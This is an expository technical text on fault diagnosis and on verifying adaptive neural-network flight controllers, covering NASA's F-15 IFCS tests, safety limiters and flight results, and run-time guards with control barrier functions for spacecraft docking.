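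This approach can also locate a fault that nobody foresaw, as long as it disturbs one of the listed equations. An open-set classifier usually cannot, because recognising that data come from an unknown fault does not easily reveal which fault it is (*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, 2020). In the tank simulation, a leak in tank 1 clearly changed residuals 5 and 6, which narrowed the fault to the water balance or the flow sensor. Residual 7 should also have reacted, which would have distinguished between the two, but it barely moved, possibly because its network was not accurate enough. A blocked outlet on tank 2 clearly changed residuals 1 and 4, which left the outlet and the level sensor as candidates. Residual 3 would have ruled out the sensor, but it jumped only briefly before returning to normal. A structural check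 shows what ideal residuals could achieve, so engineers still have to test the trained ones.

The check is useful for choosing sensors. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023) examines the hydraulic cylinders that adjust the angle of a turbine's blades. The best structural result needed only the position of each of the three cylinders and one pressure reading from each, and extra sensors did not improve fault isolation in this design.

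Structural analysis ignores numerical values, and therefore noise. The *FDITOOLS User's Guide* likewise assumes no noise when it defines isolability. Suppose a healthy sensor reads 5.0 on average, a fault raises this to 5.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The fault is detectable in principle, but if healthy and faulty machines are equally common, even the best possible diagnoser is wrong about 31 per cent of single readings. Averaging 25 independent readings cuts this to 0.6 per cent but delays the diagnosis. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) therefore measures how detectable a fault is, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test results expected with the fault and without it. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the sensor example, it is half the square of the ratio of the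 shift to the standard deviation, or 0.5.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) compares the directions in which faults shift the sensor readings. If one fault shifts two sensors by 1 and 2 and another shifts them by 2 and 4, the angle between the directions is zero, and the second fault at half strength shifts the readings exactly as the first does. The method calculates these directions from small changes around a fault-free trajectory, so its conclusions may not hold for a large fault that takes the machine far from that trajectory.

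All these checks also depend on the model's list of components and connections. If water from a leaking tank drips onto a sensor's wiring, one defect disturbs two equations that the model treats as separate. The guarantee in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* likewise holds only if the model includes the true fault, and the paper recommends additional mechanisms to detect behaviour outside the model.

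## Testing NASA's learning F-15 controller before flight

A controller can sometimes cope with an unforeseen fault without identifying it, by measuring and correcting the difference between the aircraft's motion and what the pilot asked for. NASA tried this with the Intelligent Flight Control System, an experimental neural-network controller for a modified F-15 fighter. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the Dryden Flight Research Center in California prepared it for flight.

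The established way to adjust a flight controller is gain scheduling. Engineers choose, test and store a set of controller settings for each of many speeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and the flight computer selects between them. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, explains that engineers cannot do this for every case of damage, because a control surface can jam at any angle and a wing can lose any part of its area. A controller that learns in flight does not need a stored set of settings for each case.

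Engineers could imitate damage using the test aircraft's canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings. The network ran on a separate research computer with no backup. This kept the hardware and software simple, but a fault in the computer could send wrong commands to the flight controls. The aircraft's conventional control software remained available if the network had to be disconnected.

### Two generations of network

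The first-generation controller combined a neural network trained before flight with one that learned during flight. Mackall, Nelson and Schumann explain in *Verification & Validation of Neural Networks for Aerospace Systems* (2002) that the pre-trained network reproduced 26 coefficients describing the healthy aircraft. One coefficient might give the turning effect of each extra degree between the nose and the airflow. The second network, called Dynamic Cell Structure, received both these values and estimates that other software made from sensor data in flight.

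The pre-trained network had fixed weights, so engineers could compute the output they expected and compare it with the network's. A sample specification limits the largest error to about 15 per cent of a coefficient's range and the typical (root-mean-square) error to about 5 per cent. It covers altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6, but excludes the landing configuration. Engineers could test points absent from the training data and look for sudden jumps in the network's output between them. The specification also requires outputs accurate enough to keep the aircraft stable. This is harder to check because a 15 per cent error might be harmless in one coefficient and dangerous in another.

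Mackall and colleagues gave no comparable procedure for the network that learned in flight. They wrote that its changing weights made it harder to verify, and that NASA was still researching how to do so.

The second generation learned in flight. Its network added a correction directly to the controller's commands instead of estimating coefficients. Engineers could not prepare a table of correct outputs for it, because the right correction depends on the damage.

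### From the pilot's stick to the control surfaces

Suppose the pilot pulls the stick back to command a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second. A reference model, a formula for how a well-behaved aircraft should respond, converts this command into a smooth series of desired pitch rates and accelerations. Dynamic inversion then works backwards through a stored model of the aircraft to find the surface deflections that should produce those accelerations. For example, if the stored model predicts 2 degrees per second squared of pitch acceleration for each degree of tail deflection, and the desired acceleration is 8 degrees per second squared, the controller commands 4 degrees of deflection.

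If damage has halved the tail's effect, the aircraft accelerates at only 4 degrees per second squared and falls behind the reference model. A conventional feedback controller responds to this error, xₑ, with

U_dd = K_p xₑ + K_i ∫xₑ dt + K_d dxₑ/dt.

The three terms depend on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set how strongly the controller responds to each.

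The network supplies a further correction, U_ad. Its three groups of inputs suit different kinds of fault. Sensor readings help it compensate for changes in how the aircraft responds to its own motion, and control commands help with control surfaces that have become less effective. Constant terms help when the aircraft is out of balance, for instance because a jammed surface pushes steadily in one direction.

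The software multiplies every value in one group by every value in the next. For example, the groups (1, 3) and (1, 2) give 1, 2, 3 and 6. The software then multiplies each product by a weight and adds the results to get the correction, U_ad. Engineers call this a sigma-pi network, after the mathematical symbols for sums and products. Because the correction depends on the current commands and readings, a pattern learned during one manoeuvre can help as soon as the pilot repeats that manoeuvre, whereas ordinary feedback acts only after a new error appears.

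### One update of one weight

For a single weight W with input B (one of the products above), the learning rule is

dW/dt = −G(Z·B + L·|Z|·W).

The left-hand side is the rate at which the weight changes. The adaptation gain G sets the speed of learning. The learning signal Z combines the present error, its accumulated value and its rate of change, much as U_dd does but with its own constants. The first term in the brackets moves the weight in response to the error, and the second, the error-modification term, pulls it back towards zero with a strength set by L.

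Suppose G = 0.5, L = 0.1, B = 1, Z = 2 and the weight is now −5. Then

dW/dt = −0.5 × (2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 × (−5)) = −0.5 × (2 − 1) = −0.5 per second.

After a tenth of a second, the weight is −5.05. The network's correction is also −5.05, because B is 1. Without the second term, the weight would have moved twice as far, to −5.10. If the error persists, the weight keeps falling but slows down as it approaches −10, where the two terms cancel. Once Z returns to zero, the weight and the learned correction stay where they are. Z may not return to zero as soon as the present error disappears, because it also includes the accumulated error.

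Larson and colleagues wanted a value of G that would let the network help quickly after damage without disturbing the aircraft while the pilot was trying to control it. Jacklin reports that high adaptation gains often cause rapid oscillations, especially with noisy sensors, and that engineers usually find a workable value only in detailed simulation.

### What the stability proof guarantees

Larson and colleagues state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounds on both the tracking error (the difference between the desired and actual motion) and the network's weights. Such a proof uses an energy-like quantity that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and shows that it must fall whenever it is large enough. Similarly, a ball rolling in a bowl cannot climb out because it keeps losing energy to friction.

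In the example with one weight, W² can serve as this quantity. Its rate of change is

d(W²)/dt = −2G(Z·B·W + L·|Z|·W²).

The first term in the brackets can be negative, but its size is |Z|·|B|·|W|. When |W| is greater than |B|/L, the second term is larger, so W² must fall unless Z is zero. With B between −1 and 1 and L = 0.1, a weight that starts between −10 and 10 therefore stays there, however large the error becomes. Doubling L would halve this limit, but the network could then not compensate for a fault that needed a correction of 8.

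A proof for the whole controller also has to include the tracking error, so it needs assumptions about how the aircraft moves. For example, if the equations assume that the control surfaces can always carry out their commands, the proof no longer applies once a surface reaches the end of its travel.

Even when every assumption holds, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues write in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification* that the theory does not give explicit values for the final error bound or the time needed to reach it. An aircraft that has just lost a control surface may need its controller to learn something useful within a few seconds.

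A rough calculation shows how tight the bound would have to be. At Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, a condition used in several of NASA's simulations, the F-15 travels at about 237 metres per second. At that speed, a steady pitch-rate error of 5 degrees per second adds about 2 g (twice the acceleration of gravity) to the load on the aircraft and pilot, and an error of 30 degrees per second would add nearly 13 g. A correct proof that the error never exceeds 30 degrees per second would therefore still allow errors that could break up the aircraft. NASA's test team therefore set separate limits, allowing at most 80 per cent of the structure's design load. The pilot asked for no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways when the network disconnected.

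### Tests of the software

The engineers designed the network in Simulink, a program for building control systems from block diagrams, and generated C code from it automatically. To find errors in this translation, they ran a set of inputs with known outputs in the original Simulink model, in the C code on an ordinary computer, and on the flight computer connected to a simulated aircraft. The flight computer's results could never match the others exactly, because the aircraft's data connection reduced 64-bit numbers to 16 bits. For example, a signal between −300 and 300 degrees per second would be accurate only to about 0.01 degrees per second. The engineers therefore had to decide how large a difference to accept. Small differences may matter more in a learning controller, because their effects can persist in the weights.

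For the formal tests, the team wrote requirements as "shall" statements and prepared a procedure for each, with a script that supplied the inputs and recorded the outputs. The test conductor and a witness marked each result pass or fail. The team documented every failure and classified it as a required fix, a minor limitation or a problem operators could work around. Some fixes needed only a new configuration file with different gains or limits, and the team then repeated selected tests. The team left minor problems uncorrected if fixing them would have meant building new flight software.

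Other tests checked paths through the program, the data connections and the recording of flight data. These are sound ways to find coding mistakes, but all three versions of the check case would still agree even if the learning rule were unsuitable. Mackall and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2002, writing that code verification concerns the network's software and not its training.

### Tests of the learned behaviour

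The engineers introduced faults to see what the network would learn. The pilot could select them from a cockpit display, and one set of options contained thirteen faults. Five locked the left stabilator (one of the two movable horizontal tail surfaces) at −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 degrees. In the other eight, the software multiplied the canards' gain by a number from −0.5 to 0.8, where a negative value reverses their response.

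The team ran the simulator with no network and with each of three candidate networks, both with and without faults. Pilots flew many test cards in the simulator, covering healthy flight, damage, disconnection of the network and faults in the system itself. Larson and colleagues report that all results were acceptable. These tests exercised learning directly, since the network had to find its own weights each time, but they covered only faults that the engineers had chosen. Two stabilators jammed at once, or a jam during landing, could require quite different corrections.

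The engineers also simulated what would happen if the network's output were badly wrong. They inserted a hardover, a sudden and sustained extreme command, during rolls and tight turns. They repeated each manoeuvre with the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. A separate limiter had to disconnect the network before the loads became excessive. If a run exceeded 80 per cent of the design load, the team flew that condition only if further analysis attributed the excess partly to the scripted stick movements and new runs with recorded pilot inputs stayed within the limit.

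The hardover tests are valuable because they apply regardless of what caused the hardover, which could be a programming error, a broken computer or bad learning. Other kinds of wrong command, such as a slow drift or an oscillation, would need their own tests.

The controller must keep the aircraft intact without leaving it hard for the pilot to fly. Test pilots normally rate handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). Because these ratings are subjective, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues used measurements instead in a simulation study of the F-15 controller, fitting a simple formula to the aircraft's pitch response.

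| | Healthy aircraft | Damaged aircraft, network fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency (radians per second) | 2.9 | 2.02 |
| Damping | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Delay (seconds) | 0.005 | 0.026 |

The damaged aircraft responded more slowly and with less damping, although Gupta and colleagues considered the changes in frequency and delay modest. The formula also fitted the damaged aircraft less well, so these numbers are less reliable for it. They apply after training, so they do not show how the aircraft handled while the network was still learning.

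The same study found that the network noticeably reduced the initial lurch when the canards' gain was negative, but made essentially no difference when the gain was too high. It did not change how the aircraft responded to the pilot's later stick movements in either case. A network that performs well on reversed canards may therefore add little after a different fault, even one in the same component.

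### A running measure of confidence

Preflight tests cannot show whether the network is learning well at a given moment in flight. NASA developed the Confidence Tool to assess this by calculating an error bar around the network's output. Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* describes it as intended for both testing before deployment and monitoring in operation.

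The tool uses Bayesian statistics, treating the weights as uncertain. It calculates a probability distribution for the output from the history of the training data and the current weights. It then reports an interval that should contain the correct value with 95 per cent probability. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), this interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the output.

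Suppose a simplified network has one weight with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its input is 2. Uncertainty about the weight contributes 0.4 to the standard deviation of the output. If noise in the data contributes 0.3, the total is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, and the interval is the output plus or minus 0.98. After a fault, the old data no longer describe the aircraft, and the errors grow. The two contributions might rise to 1.6 and 1.2, giving a total of 2 and an interval of plus or minus 3.9. As the network adapts and the errors shrink, the interval narrows again.

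Gupta and Schumann tested the tool in three simulations in which the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. With a healthy aircraft, the interval around the network's output widened a little as the network adjusted and then narrowed. In the other two simulations, a control surface also jammed at 1.5 seconds, at a different angle each time, and the network's corrections were much larger and the intervals much wider. In one of these two, the aircraft was close to the limit of stability, and the output oscillated strongly within a very wide interval.

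Gupta, Guenther and colleagues obtained a similar result with a canard fault at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The interval was narrow before the fault and widened sharply after it. Later pilot commands made the network adapt further, but by then the interval was much narrower. The interval's width therefore seems to be a useful sign of trouble, at least for the faults in these simulations.

It is weaker evidence about rare, large errors, because these may not follow a normal distribution. Suppose 98 per cent of errors have a size of 0.1 and the other 2 per cent have a size of 5. Their standard deviation is about 0.71, so a 95 per cent interval extends 1.4 either side and contains 98 per cent of the errors, more than the intended 95. But a normal distribution with this standard deviation would produce an error of 5 or more only about once in 400 billion outputs, whereas here one output in fifty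 has an error that large.

Jacklin and colleagues suggested that the tool could signal when to start or stop learning and, with modifications, provide a guaranteed maximum error for certification. The first use seems realistic, but a guaranteed maximum would need much more than a 95 per cent interval, which by design leaves out one value in twenty. They also acknowledged that the tool cannot show whether the network has converged on the best available weights or on inferior ones.

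### Which problems the researchers expected tools to solve

Jacklin and colleagues argued that the software in a learning controller is deterministic, since it gives the same results whenever it has the same inputs and starting weights. They were answering critics who often called such controllers unpredictable. They thought the harder questions were whether learning reaches a good answer, whether it does so quickly enough, and whether it stays stable on the way. Starting conditions also matter, because a pilot may switch the network on, or the computer may restart, at any point in a flight.

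Many learning rules change the weights in whichever direction reduces the error fastest, so they can stop at weights that are better than any nearby but not the best overall. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification of Learning*, wrote that no analytical or formal method could guarantee that learning would reach the best overall weights within a given time. His summary nevertheless lists tools to prove convergence and stability as available. The two statements are compatible only if convergence means that the weights settle, even if they don't settle at the best values.

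Once an adaptive controller works well, its commands barely change, and most of the remaining variation in the sensor readings is noise. A program that estimates how the aircraft responds to its controls may then learn from the noise and lose what it had learned before. Engineers can stop the learning when errors are small, or add small deliberate movements to keep the data informative, but Jacklin and colleagues noted that these fixes are very difficult to verify by analysis.

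They reviewed tools for several parts of the task.

| Task | Tool | What remained unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Find coding errors such as variables with no starting value | Static analysis, which examines code without running it | False alarms, and no information about learning |
| Check the logic that switches between control modes | Model checking, which explores every state the program can reach | Learning involves continuous values, and rounding them coarsely can hide important states |
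| Avoid mistakes in hand-written code | Automatic code generation | The generated code still needed certification |
| Find unstable combinations of conditions | Simulations that search in the direction where stability falls fastest | A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists |

Most of these tools were strongest on ordinary software. For the learning itself, the researchers relied mainly on simulation.

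Jacklin's 2008 paper examined the paperwork that DO-178B required for airborne software. Of 25 items, he judged six harder for an adaptive controller: the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the records of the development process. At the time, the Federal Aviation Administration had not certified any adaptive flight controller for use in US civil airspace.

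The first difficulty is specifying the requirements. For a conventional controller, engineers can specify a gain margin, which is how much the feedback can strengthen before the aircraft becomes unstable. With a gain margin of 2, the aircraft remains stable until the feedback strength doubles. An adaptive controller changes its own response, so a margin measured before the damage may not apply afterwards. Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every item in DO-178B. Jacklin agreed that a developer could write all the documents, but the standard gave no way to judge whether their contents were adequate for a learning controller, and there was no earlier approval to compare them with.

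Jacklin and colleagues expected certification to require a combination of analysis, tools and simulation, but warned that nobody knew how much more confidence several methods justified than one. Different methods can miss the same error, just as separately written versions of a program can contain the same mistake.

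## Run-time limits on learned controllers in the F-15 and in spacecraft docking

The F-15 team could not prove that its network would always learn a safe correction, so it limited how much the network's commands could affect the aircraft. Burken and Larson (2009) report in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* that the project tried to establish stability with Lyapunov methods, but the attempt "was not conclusive". They conclude that verification and validation depended on limiting the size of the commands from the network's computer.

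The main flight-control software ran on four redundant channels, but the network's computer had no backup. The engineers therefore assumed that its output could become a hardover (a sustained extreme command) at any moment.

### A monitor that acted too late

The first safety monitor compared the aircraft's state with a table of limits on quantities such as angle of attack, rotation rates, acceleration and speed. If any value went outside its limits, the software disconnected the network and the conventional controller took over. Larson and colleagues describe a simulation in which the network suddenly commanded the nose up. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the load still rose to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the lateral acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not disconnect the network. The engineers judged both results unacceptable.

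A threshold on acceleration acts too late because the aircraft has momentum. By the time the load reaches 6 g, the nose is already swinging upwards, and the control surfaces need time to stop it. For example, if the load is rising at 30 g per second and this rate falls steadily to zero over 0.3 seconds, the load climbs by another 4.5 g. Even a load of 4 g is dangerous if it is climbing fast, though it is harmless if steady. A lower threshold would leave more room, but the test flights included ordinary turns at 4 g, and the monitor would have disconnected the network during them.

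### The floating limiter

The engineers then added a floating limiter, which monitors the network's command instead of the aircraft's motion, so it can act before the aircraft responds. The limiter places a window around the command, with an upper and a lower edge, that slowly drifts to follow it. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. If the command keeps going in one direction and reaches the edge, the limiter lets it grow only as fast as the window drifts, starts a timer, and signals the network to stop learning. The limiter disconnects the network if the command is still at the edge when the timer runs out, or if it goes beyond a fixed outer limit.

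In pitch, the window setting was 52 degrees per second squared, the timer ran for 0.1 seconds and the outer limit was 300 degrees per second squared. Before a fault, the window drifted by 1 degree per second squared each second. If the window extends 52 either side of a command of zero and the command jumps to 250, the limiter lets through 52 at once and 52.1 after a tenth of a second, when it disconnects the network. A rapid oscillation between −40 and 40 would pass unchanged, because it never pushes in one direction long enough to build a large load.

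With the floating limiter, the nose-up simulation peaked at about 2.3 g. That is about 1.3 g above level flight, well within the 2 g change that the pilot would accept. In another simulation, the engineers reversed the canards' response at half strength and then inserted a hardover. Without the limiter, the aircraft reached 11 g and the forward fuselage carried more than twice its design load. The limiter reduced the peak to about 2.5 g and kept the fuselage load well below the 80 per cent limit.

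### What the limiter costs

This design cannot distinguish a hardover from a large correction that a damaged aircraft needs, so the engineers loosened the limiter after a fault. For a stabilator jammed at its trim position (which keeps the aircraft in balance), the pitch window drifted at 50 degrees per second squared each second during a three-second transition, and at 90 afterwards. A correction of 150 degrees per second squared would have to build up over about 2 seconds during the transition, or 1.1 seconds after it.

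The drift rates depended on the type and size of the fault, information the flight computers had because they had introduced the fault. They would not have this information about real damage. If the limiter stayed at its pre-fault setting, a correction of 150 would have to build up over 98 seconds, and the limiter would disconnect any network that tried to supply it much sooner.

Even with settings chosen for each fault, the limiter sometimes disconnected the network within a few computing cycles after it was switched on. Larson and colleagues report that this typically happened with the largest stabilator and canard faults, where the network had the most to correct. The problem arose in simulations with scripted stick movements. The engineers overcame it by using movements recorded from human pilots, who compensated for the aircraft's behaviour. Pilots also had to pull the stick back no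 faster than the window could drift, although they could still fly ordinary turns. Burken and Larson count 14 disconnections due to the limiter but do not separate the necessary from the needless.

### Flights with a stuck stabilator

In early 2006, two test pilots flew the F-15 in formation while the software held the left stabilator at the trim position, or 2 or 4 degrees below it. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain that a pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and also rolled the aircraft. The network used in flight was a simplified version that added up weighted inputs without multiplying them together. Engineers had also capped each weight and added dead zones, which made the network ignore small errors.

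The pilots used the Cooper–Harper scale, where anything below 4 is satisfactory, to rate how precisely they could hold position. Both gave the healthy aircraft a 2.

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
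| −4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation did not consistently improve the aircraft's handling, and it made handling considerably worse in two of pilot B's flights. In both, he experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections are out of phase with the aircraft's response and sustain the motion.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by putting the weights from the flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch correction. This weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also distorted the roll response. A larger value for another weight, in the roll network, would have restored a normal response with no apparent drawback. The network did not learn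 this value because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they observed in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but could also have made it too sensitive.

Adaptation did help in other respects. With the stabilator at −2 degrees, pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish and noticed less coupling between pitch and roll. Measurements supported both impressions. The peak of the pitch response moved from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second, closer to the reference model, and the unwanted roll from pitch commands fell by about 30 per cent near that frequency.

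The ratings are weak evidence of how much the network helped or harmed in general, because they come from only two pilots. Pilot A's rating for the first fault also improved from 5 to 3 after more practice, without any adaptation. Pilots had unconsciously learned to move the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, which left less for the network to improve and changed the data it learned from.

When Larson and colleagues fed the simulator the recorded control movements from a flight with a stuck stabilator, the simulated motion closely matched the real motion. But this kind of simulation cannot reveal a pilot-induced oscillation in advance, because the recorded movements do not change in response to the simulated aircraft. Finding one before flight requires a person at the controls, and pilot A flew the same faults without any oscillation in roll.

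### Flights with a destabilised aircraft

In a second series of flights, the software made the aircraft less stable in pitch. It multiplied the canards' normal response to the angle of attack by a number between 1 (no change) and −1.75. An aircraft can also lose stability suddenly without being damaged. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth mentions one that crashed in 1984 after its wings changed their sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel.

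Bosworth measured two stability margins. The first is how much of its strength the feedback could lose before the aircraft became unstable. The second, the phase margin, is how far the feedback could lag behind the motion before the aircraft became unstable, measured in degrees of an oscillation's cycle. The table converts the first margin from decibels to percentages.

| Canard multiplier | Tolerable loss of feedback, without and with adaptation | Phase margin, without and with adaptation |
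|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46 and 52 per cent | 47 and 47 degrees |
| −1.0 | 30 and 53 per cent | 41 and 47 degrees |
| −1.25 | 25 and 41 per cent | 28 and 41 degrees |
| −1.5 | 18 and 44 per cent | 17 and 46 degrees |
| −1.75 | 7 per cent without; not flown with | 12 degrees without; not flown with |

The network restored most of the margin lost to the larger faults, the clearest benefit in the flight results, but made little difference with the mildest fault. The aircraft also followed its reference model more closely, though a pilot could still notice the difference between the aircraft and the model.

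However, with a multiplier of −1.5, the weights kept changing when a pilot repeated a test in which he moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, and one weight reached its cap. The aircraft then followed the reference model better, but the stronger feedback reduced its stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have set the structure vibrating. The network only reduces errors, and Bosworth points out that the controller does not measure its own stability margin, so it would respond to a shrinking margin only once oscillations had started. The margins in the table assume that the weights stayed at their average during each measurement, an assumption he checked and found reasonable. When he wrote his report, the formation and tracking tasks were not complete, so there were no pilot ratings to show whether better margins made the aircraft easier to fly.

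All these flights used a locked stabilator or a changed canard response, and the pilot selected each fault from a prepared list. The flights show that the network could learn during flight without having the fault's identity as an input, but not how it would respond to damage that nobody had simulated, or whether the limiter would allow the correction.

### Monitor, switching rule and backup

The F-15 monitors are a form of run-time assurance, in which a simpler, separately checked mechanism (a guard) limits or replaces a learned controller's commands during operation. A switching guard has a monitor that predicts the effect of the next command, a backup controller that can bring the machine to a safe condition, and a rule for when the backup takes over. Engineers must calculate the set of states from which the backup can still recover, and the switch must happen before the machine leaves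 that set. In NASA's simulation, a load of 6 g and rising was within the aircraft's structural limits but already outside the recoverable set.

Suppose a spacecraft approaches a target in a straight line, and its thrusters can slow it by at most a = 0.05 metres per second squared. From speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 2 metres per second this is 40 metres, so a guard that waits until the spacecraft is 10 metres away cannot prevent a collision. The recoverable set contains every combination of distance x and speed v for which

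h = x − v²/2a

is zero or more.

The guard must also allow for the time between checks. At 41 metres and 2 metres per second, h is 1, so the spacecraft can still stop. But if the guard checks once a second and the network accelerates at full thrust until the next check, the spacecraft will be 39.0 metres away at 2.05 metres per second and will need 42.0 metres to stop. The guard therefore has to test the state that the next command would produce, and switch to full braking at 41 metres.

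A guard can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. It requires h to shrink by no more than a set fraction of its current value each second, here a tenth, so that h approaches zero but never passes it. If u is the acceleration towards the target, h changes at a rate of −v(1 + u/a), and the requirement becomes

u ≤ a(0.1h/v − 1).

At 2 metres per second, this gives the following limits.

| Distance | h | Strongest command allowed |
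|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 40 | full acceleration |
| 60 metres | 20 | no acceleration |
| 50 metres | 10 | half braking |
| 40 metres | 0 | full braking |

If the network commands full acceleration at 60 metres, the guard substitutes the closest permitted command, which is to coast. Engineers call h a control barrier function. When there are several constraints, each has its own h, and the guard solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the network's that satisfies them all.

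### Learned controllers for spacecraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory used both kinds of guard in a three-year programme on satellite control. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (STARS), describe neural networks that steer one spacecraft towards another to dock with or inspect it. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries actions in a simulation and is rewarded for good results. The docking networks worked best when they could choose any thrust within a range, because the approach needs frequent small adjustments.

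In 2005 DART, a spacecraft meant to demonstrate automatic rendezvous, collided with its target after a series of faults. STARS aimed to enforce 14 safety constraints together. Its researchers list 11, including keeping a safe distance, slowing down on approach, not pointing sensitive instruments at the Sun and keeping the battery charged. A guard that adjusts commands enforced most of the constraints. A switching guard enforced those that the researchers could not write as barrier functions, such as a limit on total fuel use.

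One constraint requires the spacecraft to always be on a path that would stay clear of the target for an extended period if its thrusters stopped working. The guard can then protect against a complete loss of thrust without detecting it. The braking example has no such protection, since a spacecraft heading straight for its target will collide if its brakes fail.

On several space-grade and commercial processors, the networks and most versions of the guard took less than 2 milliseconds per step, fast enough to run ten times a second. The researchers also tested networks and guards on small drones that imitated satellites, and reported that the system kept performing its task and stayed within its constraints despite disturbances.

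Hobbs and colleagues found that using a guard during training could steer a network towards safe and successful behaviour. But if the training did not penalise the network each time the guard intervened, the network came to depend on the guard in risky states instead of learning to avoid those states. Such a network could perform well in every test with the guard on and still be dangerous if the guard failed.

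### A proof for docking in two dimensions

Researchers at Stanford worked with the STARS team on a proof about the network itself, for a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. The proof shows that from any starting point in a bounded region around the target, the spacecraft will eventually dock and will never arrive faster than a safe speed. A docking proof has to follow the spacecraft's motion over many commands, unlike the solver-based proofs for the satellite fault classifier, which concerned a single output.

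Engineers call the first of these a liveness property (something good eventually happens) and the second a safety property (something bad never happens). A guard normally provides only safety. In the braking example, a guard that held the spacecraft 100 metres away forever would satisfy every constraint, but the spacecraft would never dock.

Hobbs and colleagues call the proof state of the art but say it shows the limits of current methods, which work only for networks with few inputs and outputs and for fairly simple motion. Describing a spacecraft's position and velocity takes four numbers in a plane and six in three dimensions, and describing its orientation and rotation takes at least six more. The proof also uses equations of motion for a working spacecraft, so it would not cover a thruster that jammed during the approach.

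### A learned controller in orbit

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a later network from this line of research, which has flown on a small satellite. The network chose which way the satellite should point, and had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The team first ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight that added attitude-control hardware. In the processor tests, they found an error in how the pointing commands were calculated, and found that the network was sending them too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres.

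In orbit, the network kept the sensor away from the Sun throughout the test. After about 1,250 seconds it no longer met the pointing requirement, because the Sun had come too close to the target direction for the network to point at the target and still avoid the Sun. When the team reran the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting state, the results closely matched those from the flight.

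The team also tested a watchdog, a statistical model that uses the network's internal signals to predict whether the network will meet its requirements. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, some 350 seconds before the network stopped meeting the pointing requirement. That warning is useful, but it comes from one event that resembled cases in the simulations used to build the watchdog. The Sun's path is also predictable, so an ordinary calculation could have given the same warning, and a broken reaction wheel would be a harder test. The team had not yet injected faulty sensors or actuators into its hardware tests, and it left the guard's results for a later publication.

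### Whether a guard makes verification of the network unnecessary

The case for relying on a guard is partly sound, because a guard can be much simpler than the network it supervises and works the same way however the network arrived at its command. Engineers can write requirements for the guard, trace them to its code and test the code by conventional methods. The F-15 team did roughly this and flew a learning controller safely without a conclusive stability proof.

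But a guard enforces only the constraints that engineers gave it. The F-15's limiter had to prevent excessive loads and sudden accelerations. Pilot B's roll oscillation involved errors too small even to trigger learning, so limits on structural load were unlikely to prevent it. Finding and explaining the problem still required evidence about the network's own behaviour.

The backup must also be able to control the faulty machine. When the limiter disconnected the F-15's network, the conventional controller took over an aircraft whose faults were only simulated. On an aircraft with real damage, the conventional controller may already have failed to maintain control. Disconnecting the network would then remove a possible source of danger, but perhaps also the only means of recovery.

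Finally, a fault can invalidate the guard's own calculation. If the approaching spacecraft has lost a fifth of its braking thrust, reducing a from 0.05 to 0.04, it needs 50 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. The guard still doesn't brake until 41 metres, so the spacecraft hits the target at 0.85 metres per second. The guard could measure the shortfall as it developed, but it would already be braking as hard as possible. Similarly, if a distance sensor reads 5 metres too far, the guard brakes at a true distance of 36 metres instead of 41, and even with full thrust the spacecraft hits the target at 0.63 metres per second. The F-15's safety monitors were less vulnerable to a single failed sensor because they used redundant inputs for everything except the sideslip angle and the network's own commands.

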